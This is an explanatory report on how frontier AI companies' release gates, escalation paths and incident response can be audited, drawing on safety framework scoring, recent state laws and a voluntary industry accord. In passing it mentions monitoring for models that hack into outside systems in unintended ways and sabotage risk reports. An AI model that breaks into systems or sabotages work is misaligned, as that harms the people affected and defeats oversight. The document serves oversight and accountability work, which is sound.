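# Auditing how AI companies release models, escalate safety concerns and respond to incidents

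## What a governance audit of an AI company is

A governance audit is an independent examination of who in an organisation has the right to make decisions, who oversees them, and how a concern reaches somebody with the authority to act on it. At a company that builds advanced AI, the most important decisions are about safety. If the company released a model, for example, an auditor would want to know who agreed to the release, what they had read beforehand, and whether anyone objected.

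A governance audit examines how an AI company makes decisions about a model, rather than the model itself. Whether a model turns out to be harmful doesn't show how carefully the company approved it. For example, one executive may have approved a harmless model after seeing only two slides. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes the aim as checking that the right people make the right decisions with the right information. The paper adapts internal audit methods, long familiar in banks and listed companies, to AI.

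The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Because the best systems keep improving, a company that doesn't improve its own can stop qualifying. A company counts as a developer if it trains such a system from scratch or substantially extends the abilities of an existing one, but not if it only builds a product on another company's model.

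By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it must do when a model crosses a risk threshold. The risks are mostly catastrophic ones, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. An auditor often can't tell from these documents who may approve or veto a release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve and found it generally unclear who makes the final decision.

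An audit compares what an organisation did, or what it claims, with some standard, on evidence that the auditor has gathered systematically. The standard may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own framework. Usage varies a little. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, prefer the word "review" where a company has set the rules for itself, and associate "audit" with legal duties and with more formal work that yields more confidence. Brundage and colleagues speak of audits in both cases, provided that outsiders do the work and see non-public information. The wider sense suits governance better, because many of the rules on who may release a model are still the companies' own. (Whether a company kept its rules is, of course, a separate matter from whether the rules are any good.)

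AI companies already commission a fair amount of outside testing, but this testing differs from a governance audit. In a model evaluation, researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to measure its capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology or to detect misbehaviour. In a red-team exercise, people deliberately attack the model or its safeguards to find failures that nobody had anticipated. A security certificate such as ISO 27001, which Anthropic holds, attests that a company manages its information security to a published standard. A company could do well on all of these without knowing who approved a particular release. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

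A governance auditor considers model evaluations as part of the information that decision-makers had. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard, according to which an independent evaluation often needs twenty business days or more. A governance auditor will ask who set the timetable and whether the people who approved Astra knew how short the test had been.

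### Model, system and governance

Gomez and colleagues divide what an audit can examine into three levels. At the model level, auditors examine the model's behaviour and how it is tested. They check whether dangerous-capability evaluations reflect what the model can do and whether the filters that block harmful outputs hold up under attack. At the system level, they examine the safeguards around the model, including access controls, logging, monitoring and protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). At the governance level, they examine board oversight, safety committees and the authority to approve, block or override a release.

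The levels differ in how long a finding stays true, how much the audit costs the company, and how much it delays a launch. Gomez and colleagues rate them as follows. The last row is for an audit that combines all three levels.

| Level | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Delay to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast: new attacks and new model designs overtake them | High: scarce specialists, special infrastructure, repeated testing | High: can hold up a release directly and force new test runs |
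| System | Medium: logging and access controls change more slowly than models | Medium: ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of it | Medium: touches critical infrastructure, usually off the main release path |
| Governance | Slowly: decision rights and oversight bodies seldom change | Low: interviews, documents and walkthroughs | Low: adds procedure and reporting |
| All three | Slowly: controls at one level can reveal or make up for decay at another | High: needs several disciplines | Medium: the company can schedule the parts around a launch |

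These ratings rest on reasoning rather than measurement, and the favourable row for governance deserves some suspicion. Decision rights may seldom change in a bank, but Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that such growth can produce new departments and reporting lines well before the next yearly audit. Documents and interviews are also cheap to examine, but they can look sound while the technical controls are failing, as happened at the credit agency Equifax before its 2017 breach.

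Three procedures bear most directly on a frontier developer's safety decisions. A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until named people have found that stated conditions hold. An escalation pathway is how a concern gets from the person who has it to someone who can act. Incident response is what the company does when a model or safeguard causes harm, or acts or fails outside permitted limits. Gomez and colleagues place gates and escalation at the governance level and incident response at the system level, so an audit of all three has to cover both levels.

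Brundage and colleagues divide a company into models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, and they place incident response protocols under governance. Treating these protocols as technical also makes sense, because a response plan must settle who has the authority to order a model shut down, but it also depends on the shutdown working. The sample audit plan in Gomez and colleagues' paper allots 80 days to incident response, compared with 100 for an audit of cyber-capability testing. The auditors need the incident response policy, the team's charter, the playbooks, the incident logs, interviews with the response team and the results of tabletop exercises (rehearsals in which staff talk through an invented emergency). They also need access to the containment and rollback mechanisms, which a lawyer could not assess from meeting minutes.

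A narrow audit can also lead to what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction error, in which the auditor assesses one part of the company accurately but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. Their examples include an audit that finds the flagship product well controlled while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the firm. An auditor could make the same error with release gates by confirming that everyone signed off properly on a public release, but missing that the company's own engineers had already used the model for two months with no gate on internal use.

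### Whether a rule is sound, and whether people followed it

Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness separately from its operating effectiveness. For example, a company may have a rule that no model is released until the head of safety has read the full evaluation report and signed it. Design effectiveness is whether the rule would do its job if people followed it as written. It might not if the rule sets no minimum time between the report's arrival and the signature, or if the head of safety answers to the executive who promised customers a launch date. Operating effectiveness is whether people did follow the rule, and whether it worked, over a period. To test that, an auditor takes the past year's releases and compares the dates on which the testers finished the report, the head of safety signed it, and the model went live. One release with these dates in the right order is only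 weak evidence that the rule is operating effectively, while a signature dated the day after launch is stronger evidence that it is not.

Gomez and colleagues suggest, among other tests, searching for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a release. This is a good test, but a failure to find any cases is hard to interpret. The company may have submitted only well-prepared models for review, or the review may be a formality that nobody expects a model to fail. The auditor has to find out which, most likely by asking the people who prepared the models whether they ever held one back.

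Audits also provide different levels of assurance, though these can sound alike in a press release. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence in a conclusion, and it requires sufficient and appropriate evidence. Limited assurance is a lower level of confidence and requires less evidence. With limited assurance, the auditor might conclude that the documents the company supplied about Tuesday's release show no sign that anyone bypassed the gate. With reasonable assurance, the auditor might check the documents against other evidence and conclude that the gate operated as written for every release sampled that year.

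In practice, reasonable and limited assurance differ largely in how much access the auditor has. Gomez and colleagues explain that reasonable assurance needs a minimum of access to evidence. An auditor who has less can offer only limited assurance and should explain how the missing access affects the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels, but the older two-level distinction is common to many industries. Misunderstanding of what assurance provides is also common across industries. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees (no fraud) and the more modest job that auditors take on.

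### Four kinds of evidence about one release

Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer might use into structural, procedural, operational and technical categories, and Gomez and colleagues use the same categories for internal audit. The categories run roughly from what a company intends to what its AI systems do, and the information becomes more sensitive in that order.

Structural evidence, such as organisation charts, governance policies and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. For a release decision, an auditor would naturally read the minutes of the board's risk committee to see whether the company released the model while a recorded safety concern was still open. Minutes fit the category somewhat awkwardly because they record what people did, while most structural evidence states what the company intends to do. Structural evidence is the least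 dangerous kind to share, and Gomez and colleagues consider it the clearest case for giving auditors unrestricted access.

Procedural evidence shows how the company turns its policies into working instructions. Here, this would be the internal release procedure, which lists the test results that approvers must receive before they meet. An auditor can use it to judge the procedure's design. If the list asks only for a summary of the red-team findings, the approvers could follow the procedure exactly and never see the worst result. Such documents are moderately sensitive because a detailed account of a safeguard helps anyone who wants to get around it.

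Operational evidence shows the auditor what people did. It comes from interviews, incident records, internal messages and walkthroughs, in which an employee takes the auditor through a process step by step. For Tuesday's release, the auditor might ask the engineer who ran the last round of tests whether she had doubts, whom she told and what response she got. Without such evidence, an auditor can confirm that a sensible rule exists but not whether it works. That gap mattered at Boeing, where staff did not follow procedures that existed on paper. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about compliance problems they had kept from senior management, but they also warn that employees may censor themselves when a reviewer is present.

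Technical evidence comes from the systems themselves and includes logs, evaluation outputs, code and model weights. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the version the safety team tested may not be the one customers received. An auditor can check this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two sets of weights. If the fingerprints differ, the approvers signed off on a different model from the one released. Gomez and colleagues regard technical access as less critical for governance audits than for the other levels. That seems right in general, but this check is an exception.

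Technical material is the most dangerous to hand over, since stolen weights could let somebody run a powerful model without its safeguards. However, a company can usually share some of this material without sharing all of it. When the nonprofit METR examined OpenAI's plans for testing whether bad actors could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous, it worked from documentation of the method and did not need the weights. METR could therefore comment on whether the method was adequate, but it did not test the model directly.

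### Who does the work

An internal audit team consists of employees who examine the rest of the company and report directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. They know the company, can follow a fix from one year to the next, and can work without confidential information leaving the company's security perimeter. Outsiders, however, may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. Staffing is also difficult because the people best able to audit a safety team tend to come from that team. They would be checking controls they had helped build unless the company required a cooling-off period first.

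An outside firm looks more independent, arrives with a tested method and can start sooner. It also knows less about how the company really works, and it must either take sensitive material outside the company or do without it. Homewood and colleagues list as candidates the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), consultancies, law firms, security auditors, and specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. An accounting firm knows how to test a sign-off procedure but may not know how to judge a model evaluation. An evaluation firm is likely to have the opposite problem, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two for a more ambitious review. An outside firm that also sells consulting to the company it audits is less independent, because it could lose business by writing a harsh report. NPR raises this worry about Accenture's new role as an embedded assessor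 at Anthropic.

In a mixed arrangement, which auditors call co-sourcing, an internal chief audit executive is responsible for the audit plan and reports to the board, and outside specialists join for particular jobs. The company can then keep its most sensitive material for its own auditors while outsiders take a visible part in the reviews that the public cares about. The two groups have to coordinate, and there is some risk that neither takes full responsibility for a finding. Gomez and colleagues think this arrangement offers the best balance for frontier developers. It can also be a transitional step. The British bank Monzo went from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 through a mixed arrangement to a largely in-house team by 2024.

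Brundage and colleagues argue that internal audit alone is too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. How much this matters depends largely on who will rely on the result. A board that wants to know whether its release gate works may learn more from its own auditors than from outside ones, because its own can easily question staff, but a regulator or customer has little reason to trust what those auditors report.

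By late 2025, few companies had committed in writing to either course. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve safety frameworks a score of zero for the involvement of internal audit. They scored only what companies had written down, so practice may be better or worse. Since then, six large companies have promised something close to the mixed arrangement in a voluntary agreement signed with President Trump in late September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the agreement, each company operates its own controls, an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The agreement names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could both honour it with audits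 of very different depth.

### How often

An audit finding describes a particular period and becomes less useful afterwards. How quickly a company replaces it depends on how often the company revises its audit plan, which lists the areas due for examination, and how often it carries out the audits themselves. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, requires the plan to be based on a risk assessment done at least once a year and recommends reviewing it every quarter. Revising the plan takes little effort, but each audit involves weeks of interviews and document requests that take up the time of people with other work to do.

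Across industries, auditors usually review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk ones every one to two years and low-risk ones every two to three. Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly cycle suitable for governance and stable system controls, and would reserve half-yearly or quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas or the period after a serious incident. They think continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time, could suit fast-changing technical controls, although the software itself would also need auditing.

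Brundage and colleagues take a similar view, but distinguish between a company's procedures and its individual decisions. They would examine the procedures for release gates and incident response once or twice a year, since these change slowly, and have each major release or serious incident trigger its own review. A yearly audit can establish that a release gate is well built, but it will reach a recent decision only months later, when there may be several more to review. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a company keeping that pace would make about three release decisions between annual audits.

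If reports emerge that Tuesday's model was released without a required safety sign-off, the board can order an ad hoc review, a short unscheduled audit of a single matter, without waiting for the yearly audit. Gomez and colleagues give this as a reason for such a review. The review takes six to eight weeks and yields limited assurance. With 110 days between releases, the company would be about halfway to its next one when the review ended.

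## The rules an auditor measures a company against

An audit finding is a gap between what a company did and what a rule required. Auditors call these rules the audit criteria. If a company's policy requires the head of safety to approve every release, a release she never approved is a finding. But if the policy only asks senior staff to take part as appropriate, the auditor may consider the same release reckless but can't report a breach, because the policy required nothing specific.

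Most criteria for frontier developers come from the companies' own safety frameworks, and some of these contain much more precise promises than others. Stelling and colleagues quote a fairly precise one from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 commits to writing internal reports with detailed results of its capability evaluations "at least once every six months". It also commits to sharing the results with two named bodies, its Frontier AI Governance Board and its Executive Leadership Committee. An auditor can turn this into test questions almost word for word:

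- On what dates did G42 complete its reports, and did more than six months ever pass between one and the next?
- Did both bodies receive the results, and when?
- Did each report contain detailed results, or only a summary?

An auditor should be able to confirm the dates and recipients from G42's files. Deciding whether a report was detailed takes some judgement, but the auditor can base it on the report itself.

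Google DeepMind makes a much vaguer promise in version 3.0 of its framework. After a model's release, its safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk) "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". An auditor could ask whether monitoring had revealed anything new, whether anyone thought the safety case needed updating, and whether anyone then updated it. The answers might be worrying, but none would show a breach, because the company promised only that an update may follow, even if the monitoring team declares one necessary.

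Google DeepMind had been more specific in version 2.0, which said that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". An auditor could have checked this by comparing the date of the last red-team exercise with the date of the safety case. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils involved in governance, but in version 3.0 the company replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues note that a company may simplify its public wording without changing what its staff do. An auditor should therefore also ask for the internal procedures, which may contain the names and deadlines that the public document lacks.

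Other promises depend on facts the auditor can't see. In the 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached similarly dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. To decide whether Anthropic had used this clause properly, an auditor would need to know how well the other developer protects its models.

### Making a vague promise testable

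Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to measure compliance with a framework. In the simplest, the reviewer grades each promise as the company wrote it, for example as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. This is cheap, and outsiders can easily follow the results, but two reviewers could grade the same vague promise differently.

A company can also translate its promises into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can check. Homewood and colleagues give an invented example that happens to suit Google DeepMind's promise. The objective is that the safety case stays accurate after the model's release, and five controls support it:

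- Two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case.
- On-call engineers have a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model (their account of how the AI system could lead to harm) every quarter.
- Staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

The reviewer picks controls at random and records whether the company has implemented each one. The company must have the controls in place before the review starts, because otherwise the reviewer would be testing staff against rules they had never seen. Finding five controls implemented doesn't prove that the company has met the objective. Staff could meet after every release and still leave an error in the safety case, so a good auditor would read the safety case too.

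The most elaborate method is to grade how well developed each process is, usually on five levels. If a company promises to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities, the lowest level might mean that it hardly forecasts at all. The middle level, which companies often choose as their target, might mean that it forecasts consistently and managers use the forecasts to prepare. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes further than a compliance review needs, because only one of the levels corresponds to compliance.

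A reviewer who can't tell whether a company kept a promise can report that, too. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list the promises that need clearer wording. They also recommend replacing optional clauses with conditional ones. For instance, Anthropic wrote that it "may" seek outside experts' input before it makes final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards, but it could have named the conditions under which it must seek it.

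Such a list also makes comparisons between companies fairer. If auditors published only the number of breaches, a company with vague promises would look better than one with precise promises. For example, G42 would break its promise by finishing a report a week late, but a company that promised reports "as appropriate" could hardly break its promise at all.

### Compliance reviews and adequacy reviews

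A compliance review examines whether a company follows its safety framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risks. Homewood and colleagues distinguish the two and write only about compliance reviews.

A company can comply fully with an inadequate framework. It might deliver a report on its evaluations every six months, as promised, but release a new model every 110 days, so that some models reach customers before any report covers them. It might also set its threshold for dangerous capabilities so high that staff could follow every step correctly and still release a model that could seriously help someone make a weapon.

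Anthropic promised in its 2025 framework to have outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". There is a reasonable case for starting with compliance, because an auditor can often establish it from records, while the adequacy of a company's safety measures depends on disputed judgements about how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards would hold. However, a compliance review tests a company against promises it chose itself, so the company can make the review easier by promising less.

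Homewood and colleagues set out six questions that a company should settle before a compliance review:

- Who conducts the review?
- What information does the reviewer see?
- How does the reviewer measure compliance?
- What does the company disclose afterwards?
- Does a bad result delay any training or release?
- When does the review take place?

The suggested options for each question range from minimalist to comprehensive. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and grades the framework as written. The company then announces that a review took place, but does not delay any actions or commit to a date for the next review. In the comprehensive version, an accounting firm and technical specialists test a detailed set of controls every year, with access to all kinds of evidence. The company publishes a summary and shares fuller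 results confidentially with selected government bodies and customers. It also delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

Homewood and colleagues believe that leading companies could manage a minimalist or moderately ambitious version in their first review. The minimalist version would tell outsiders very little, though. A company could truthfully announce a review that had almost no chance of finding a problem, because the reviewer would have little evidence of what staff did and, if the framework was vague, little to compare that evidence with.

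The most important question for a release is whether a bad review result would delay anything. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company decide before the review which areas it must comply in and which actions it would delay until it does. One such area might be how the company determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If the company hasn't listed the key areas in advance, managers with a launch date to meet could decide that the reviewer's findings fall outside them. Even with a list, managers might rush through a superficial fix.

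Publishing less of a review can make it more candid, because staff and managers have less to fear from it. Reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, are confidential, but a plant may disclose that one took place. A published summary will be more credible if the reviewer writes it, since the company might leave out the worst findings.

Employees may follow rules more carefully around the time of an expected review, so a yearly review could give too favourable a picture of the other eleven months. If each major release triggers a review, staff will be most careful when the company is making its riskiest decision. However, the review may delay the release, which companies are likely to resist.

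### What twelve companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to see how useful they are to an auditor. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

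The overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The results for governance were uneven, as these criteria show:

| What the framework should establish | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| How the company decides whether a model may proceed (a "go/no-go" protocol) | 75%, shared by six companies | Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more; xAI and Cohere scored 10% |
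| Who owns each risk | Microsoft, 75% | Nine scored 25% or less |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | The median was 0% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored 0% |
| Escalation procedures | Nvidia, 75% | Five scored 10% or less |

The good results for go/no-go protocols seem to conflict with Stelling and colleagues' view that it is generally unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. This may be partly because a company can describe a decision process in some detail without naming the person who decides. OpenAI makes its "Leadership" responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the evidence. An auditor could confirm that someone senior had approved a model, but could not confirm that it was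 the right person.

Risk ownership is weak even at some companies that scored well in other areas. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this officer makes the risk decisions or advises and challenges the people who do. An auditor needs to know, because someone who does both would be checking their own decisions.

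The escalation scores mostly reflect plans for emergencies. Nvidia scored 75% for committing to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans, and Anthropic scored 50% for promising to develop procedures for incidents, such as pausing training. A company with a low escalation score may still have channels through which staff can report concerns, because a separate criterion covers those. Microsoft scored 10% or less on escalation but 75% on that criterion.

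A company can also score well for a promise that is badly designed or broken. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They disclose that they work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework. G42 came second of the twelve for governance, so readers may want to check its scores against the published quotations and reasoning.

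Companies could improve their promises by copying one another. A framework that matched the best score on every governance criterion would earn 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted practices that banks and airlines have used for years. They also suggest that some scores may be high because companies with less advanced models face less pressure to act on their promises, and so promise more.

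Companies keep changing their frameworks, so an auditor must establish which version applied on the day of a decision. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that no longer committed it to pausing unilaterally. If the company trained a model that January and released it in March, the auditor would have to judge the decision to train under version 2.2 and the decision to release under its replacement.

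### Who has to undergo an audit

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Its audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had group revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

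The Act requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the auditor examines compliance with both duties, so a company's own promises become legal criteria. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company reviews risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally, and how it responds to serious incidents. But the Act mostly requires the company to describe its approach to each subject, without specifying how strict the approach must be. A company could satisfy much of the Act with promises as loose as Google DeepMind's on safety cases.

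The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has designated senior people to carry out the framework and given them real power. This assessment depends less on the company's wording than other parts of the audit do. It is directly relevant to risk ownership, on which most of the twelve companies scored poorly. The auditor must also describe any material departures from the Act's requirements and the reasons for them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and justify its redactions as far as it safely can.

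The duty under Illinois law to have a framework begins on the same day as the earliest audits. An auditor who started in early 2028 would have only a few weeks of conduct under that law to examine, so they could say more about how the controls are designed than about whether they work over time. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

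*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the frontier AI laws of California and New York don't require independent audits. California's SB 53 does allow fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

California has instead begun to regulate the auditors. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, effective 1 January 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI systems and models. The state will set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, and will convene working groups to identify safety standards. On the same day, the governor signed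 AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but the working groups may eventually give auditors criteria that the companies didn't write.

In the European Union, the AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it meets them by signing a Code of Practice, under which it must supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter covers who is responsible for large-scale risks, from the board down. It calls for internal assurance that the company manages these risks adequately, and for external assurance where appropriate. An auditor could check whether a company has assigned these responsibilities, but the words "where appropriate" make it much harder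 to show that a company should have sought external assurance when it did not.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is wider in scope but has no legal force. Its four layers are a company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that should make sure the company fixes any problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the controls should operate during both training and deployment, and should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as models that hack into systems in unintended ways.

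Under the accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs its monitoring to catch half of a model's attempts to break into outside systems, and the monitoring does catch half, an auditor who applied the accord literally would have nothing to report. To object that half is too few, the auditor would need a standard of adequacy, which the accord doesn't supply.

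The accord also lacks penalties and a supervising agency, according to the National Law Review, although President Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no qualifications for auditors, doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. If those meetings produce specific written standards, an auditor could hold all six companies to the same rules.

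## Release gates

Many of the promises in a safety framework take effect at a release gate. A complete gate has six parts:

- a trigger, which is the event that brings a model to the gate, such as a plan to sell access to it or a test score above some threshold
- conditions that must hold before the model may proceed
- required evidence, which the people deciding must have in front of them
- a decider, meaning a named person or committee
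- a power to refuse, so that a "no" from the decider really does stop the model
- a default, which is what happens if nobody decides in time

A release gate's default, meaning what happens when the approver gives no answer, is easy to overlook. Suppose a company's head of safety must approve every release, but on launch day she is ill and hasn't read the test results. If the release must wait for her, the default is "no". If the product team may take her silence as consent, the default is "yes", and a model can go out without anyone's approval.

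People disagree more about the conditions for release. Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, with a measurable standard that the safeguards must reach once the score passes a threshold. The threshold should include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A company that can't reach the standard should pause.

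OpenAI's main condition is looser than that. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the current version, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An auditor could establish that somebody at OpenAI had judged the risks small enough, but would have no fixed standard for checking that judgement.

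A release condition can also depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A model that failed the gate could therefore pass it later without any change to the model or its safeguards. An auditor would have to find out who at OpenAI decides whether a rival's model is similar enough.

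### Advisory reviews and launch checklists

In an advisory review, experts examine a model and recommend what to do, but someone else can release it against their advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group conducts such reviews. Its review is part of a gate only if the release must wait for the decision that follows. OpenAI's leaders may also decide without the group, so an auditor should check how often they have.

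A launch checklist sets out the jobs to finish before a release, such as running the biology tests, writing the model card and briefing the support staff. A team could truthfully tick "biology tests completed" even if the model gave detailed help with a dangerous pathogen during those tests. A release gate requires somebody to judge whether the result is good enough. Checklists are still useful because they make it more likely that the evidence is ready when that person needs it.

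### Who decides at each company

OpenAI has described its release decisions more fully than any other large developer. Staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI explained in April 2025 that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports, assesses the risk that would remain, and advises Leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, so it can release a model even if the group advised against it, or withhold one the group considered safe enough. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

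The quality of the group's recommendation depends partly on the staff who write the reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. An auditor should establish whether that reporting line was in place for each release, and whether anyone on it was also responsible for the launch date.

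OpenAI is also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. It said on 18 August 2026 that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, so the version of April 2025 appears to remain in force. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which publicly summarises how it meets the EU's Code of Practice, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers its own approach to severe risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The two overlap, so an auditor who finds a breach of one should check whether it is also a breach of the other.

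Anthropic's release gate was much stricter at first than it is now. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under later versions, staff wrote a report arguing that a new model was still far enough below the dangerous thresholds, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision.

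Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, completely rewrote the policy and dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. An auditor can't test compliance with this provision, because Anthropic would not breach the policy by declining to pause in a worrying situation.

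There is a reasonable case for dropping such a pledge, since a developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals without making anybody safer. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI later made a related complaint, citing the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September 2026 as a reason for industry-wide standards. Still, the original pledge let outsiders know in advance what would happen if a safeguard was missing. A Risk Report may describe the danger in more detail, but readers have to guess what Anthropic will do about it.

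Oversight from outside Anthropic's management has grown. Since version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, the Long-Term BenefitRust, a body that elects members of Anthropic's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also receives regular briefings. These powers cover the evidence about risk, so an auditor would have to check separately whether the Trust or the board can stop a particular release. Version 3.3, from May 2026, refined how Anthropic updates its account of a single model's risks between regular reports. The auditor should check whether Anthropic must complete such an update before releasing the model, and whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision.

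Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can be hard. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had by then promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle a threshold that is hard to assess, because the company must produce the evidence even when it believes the model has not crossed it.

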